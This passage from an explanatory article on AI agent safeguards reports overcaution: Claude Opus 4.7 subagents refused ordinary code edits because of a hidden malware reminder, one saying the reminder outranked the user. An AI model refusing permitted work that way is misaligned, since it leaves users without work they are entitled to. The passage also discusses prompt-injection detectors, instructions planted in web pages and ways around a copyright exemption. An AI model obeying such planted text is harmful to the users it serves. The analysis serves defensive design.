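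Microsoft has published a similar set of rules for developers, the Agent Control Specification. It defines eight points at which a program can check an agent, including before and after each tool call. Each tool can have a clearance, such as "internal" for an email tool. The system compares the clearance with the labels on the data, then allows the action, warns about it, denies it or escalates it. Microsoft gives the example of a credential for the messaging service Slack, which is fine for posting a meeting summary but becomes risky once the agent has read a confidential document.

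The specification checks each call separately, so the developer's program has to supply the history every time. If the program omits the confidential document, the policy can't take it into account. The specification also "fails closed", meaning that a fault in the policy or in a classifier it consults counts against the action. This is safer, but a broken classifier could halt harmless work, as a false positive would.

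Neither system would catch a model giving a dangerous recipe to the user who asked for it, because they control where data goes and which actions the agent takes, and here the user is the intended recipient.

### Discounting text the agent was given

Labels could help with copying too. An ordinary recitation check might score the share of the output's word sequences that it finds in its index of protected text. A source-aware check would first remove the sequences that were already in material the user or a tool supplied:

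- ordinary score = output sequences in the index ÷ all output sequences
- source-aware score = output sequences in the index but not in the supplied text ÷ all output sequences

Suppose an agent edits a file and writes 200 sequences, 150 of which are in the index. The ordinary score is 75%, and most filters would probably stop the edit. But if 148 of those 150 were in the file the agent read, excluding them leaves two and lowers the score to 1%. This example is hypothetical, though mccoyb's success with a pasted copy of the GPL is a hint that Anthropic's filter might work similarly.

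The extra computing would be small, since a Bloom filter with a 1% error rate could hold a context of a million tokens in about 1.2 megabytes. The score needs more care. If an agent copies 900 sequences from the user's file and recites 100 from a novel, the source-aware score is only 10%, although everything the model added came from the novel. Dividing instead by the 100 sequences that were not in the file gives 100%. Looking for long unbroken runs of unexplained matches would also catch the novel.

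Small edits leave some matches unexplained. Changing one word in the middle of a passage creates ten ten-word sequences that aren't in the original file. If the index contains the edited version, as it might for a licence notice with a newer year, the filter finds ten matches in a row. The limit would have to be higher than ten to let the edit through.

The filter would also have to avoid treating the model's own earlier output as supplied text. Each step's output returns as context, so a passage that got past the filter once could otherwise pass freely afterwards. Labels let the filter distinguish what the model wrote from what it read.

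This design would suit the Gemini cases, where users had supplied contracts or other documents for the model to analyse. It wouldn't have helped with most of the blocked software licences, because Claude was probably writing those from memory. Leaving licences out of the index is the better remedy for those cases.

Copyright holders can reasonably object that users can supply works they have no right to copy. For example, someone could give an agent a pirated novel and ask for a clean new edition. Blocking that output protects the publisher only a little, because the user already has the text. The objection is stronger when an agent finds song lyrics on a website and writes them out for a user who never had them, because the effect is much the same as if the model had recited the song from memory.

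A provider could exempt the user's files but not web pages, though a user could get around this by downloading the page first. A narrower exemption would cover only text that the agent writes back into the project it came from. That would allow an updated year in a licence notice but not the song lyrics. It would also exclude the developers who extract text from their own documents, unless the provider accepted their claim to hold the rights.

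### Detectors for planted instructions

For prompt injection, source labels usually lead to stricter checks on what an agent reads. Microsoft distinguishes attacks that a user types into a prompt from instructions that a third party hides in a document. A user who asks an agent to ignore its earlier instructions may have changed their mind, but the same request on a web page carries no authority.

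Anthropic says auto mode includes a probe that scans file contents, web pages, command output and responses from outside tools before the agent reads them. If something looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. The content still reaches the agent, so a false positive does little harm as long as the model responds sensibly to the warning. Any action prompted by a hostile page must still pass the action classifier. Anthropic reports error rates for that classifier but not for the probe.

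Other injection detectors have also had a problem with false positives. In 2024 Hao Li and Xiaogeng Liu published NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts that contain words common in attacks, such as "ignore". The accuracy of leading detectors fell to about 60% on these texts, not much better than guessing, because they had learned to react to those words. Li and Liu trained a detector to rely less on them, and it did much better. Harmless documents such as manuals, recipes and installation guides are also full of instructions. When Meta released the second version of its detector, Prompt Guard, in 2025, it dropped the category for instructions embedded in documents, which it had found too broad to be useful.

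Developers are still adjusting for this. gstack, an open-source toolkit for Claude that includes a browser agent, combines several detectors. According to its documentation, two must agree before it blocks a user's text, partly because answers on the programming site Stack Overflow read like instructions to an agent. A change proposed in 2026 raised the score each must reach from 0.60 to 0.75. It also set a higher threshold, 0.92, for certain detectors to block text on their own, because they can't tell an attack on the agent from a phishing message aimed at the user.

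According to gstack's documentation, one confident detector is enough to block tool output, because "the content wasn't user-authored, so the FP [false positive] concern doesn't apply". That reasoning is wrong for an agent that has to read the page, since a Stack Overflow answer is just as harmless when a tool fetches it as when a user pastes it in. The stricter rule can still be justified, because planted instructions are a bigger danger in web pages, but it will probably cause more false alarms on the material the agent depends on. If two detectors each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless pages, and their errors were independent, requiring both to agree would reduce the rate to 0.25%.

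Microsoft's Spotlighting option labels documents for the model by converting them into base-64, a coded form of text, so that the model can tell them apart from instructions. Microsoft reports that this reduced the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2% in experiments with OpenAI's GPT models. Spotlighting doesn't block anything, so a harmless document can't cause a false alarm. But encoding makes documents longer, sometimes too long for the model, and Foundry doesn't yet support Spotlighting for agents.

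### The malware reminder in Claude Code

A warning causes fewer interruptions than a block only if the model interprets it correctly. Users of Claude Code found that the program attached a hidden reminder to the contents of every file the model read. rentierdigital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, a post on a developer's personal blog, reproduces the text from reports on GitHub. The reminder is a warning that the file may be malware, with instructions to look for signs of this and alert the user to any. It ends, "You MUST refuse to improve or augment the code."

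The last sentence is ambiguous. It means that the model must refuse if the file is malware when read with the sentence before it, but it forbids any improvement to any file when read alone. rentierdigital theorizes that earlier models inferred the missing condition, while Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, often did not because it follows instructions more literally. In one report, a user had five subagents working in parallel on the same proposed code change. Two finished, but three refused to edit the code, and one of those explained that reminders from the program took precedence over the user's instructions.

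That explanation supports the theory because it attributes the problem to the reminder rather than to anything in the files. But all five subagents presumably received the same reminder, so its wording can't be the whole cause. The blog suggests that the files each one read and the length of the conversation made the difference. A better test would be to rerun the same five tasks several times without the reminder. rentierdigital reports no such test. It also acknowledges that Anthropic has not confirmed the diagnosis and that a separate classifier may have contributed.

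Another user intercepted Claude Code's traffic and counted 10,040 reminders in 32 days, none of them attached to actual malware. The number of file reads may be lower, because Claude Code resends the conversation at every step and the count may include the same reminder many times. The blog estimates that the reminders used about 5.3 million tokens a month, or more than 500 tokens each, although the text it reproduces is only 45 words long. Either the estimate counts each reminder repeatedly or it includes other text. Nearly all the reminders still concerned harmless files, as expected when a program attaches the same warning to everything.

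The model itself, not a content filter, refused these edits, because of text that the user neither wrote nor saw. Anthropic's program had also put its own instruction inside a tool result, where the model normally has to be wary of instructions. A separate label for text from the program would have made the source clear, though the ambiguous sentence would still have needed rewriting. rentierdigital suggests putting the condition first: if the file appears to be malware, refuse to improve it; otherwise, continue normally.

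Auto mode's probe avoids part of this problem because it warns the agent only when something looks suspicious. Most files arrive without a warning, and the agent has a reason to take a warning seriously when it gets one.

### When the file contains the request

The main objection to exempting text the agent reads is that a file can contain the harmful request itself, like the question in notes.txt. A source label records how a passage reached the model, but not who wrote it or what the user wants done with it. Exempting only trusted sources doesn't solve this, because the most obvious source to trust would be the user's own folder, where the user can write anything.

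NVIDIA's guide to tools shows how unchecked text can reach an answer. In its example, a tool that should return a customer's number returns the words "BOMB ME" instead. When the system checks only the user's input, the model typically repeats the phrase in its reply. Adding a check on the output results in a refusal. The output check catches the phrase because it looks alarming on its own, unlike a list of temperatures and times.

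As a compromise, an exchange classifier could read the file but act only when the model's output, read together with the file, appears harmful. An agent could then remove duplicate lines from a blocklist without raising an alarm, and the classifier would still use a request hidden in a file as evidence against an answer that fulfilled it. For dangerous knowledge, this gives up little protection because the model reveals nothing until it writes.

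Under this compromise, the provider pays for some output before the filter can act, and a late refusal can cut off a tool call halfway. The classifier would also need training on harmless work with alarming files, or it might treat a faithful summary of a malware report as help with the malware.
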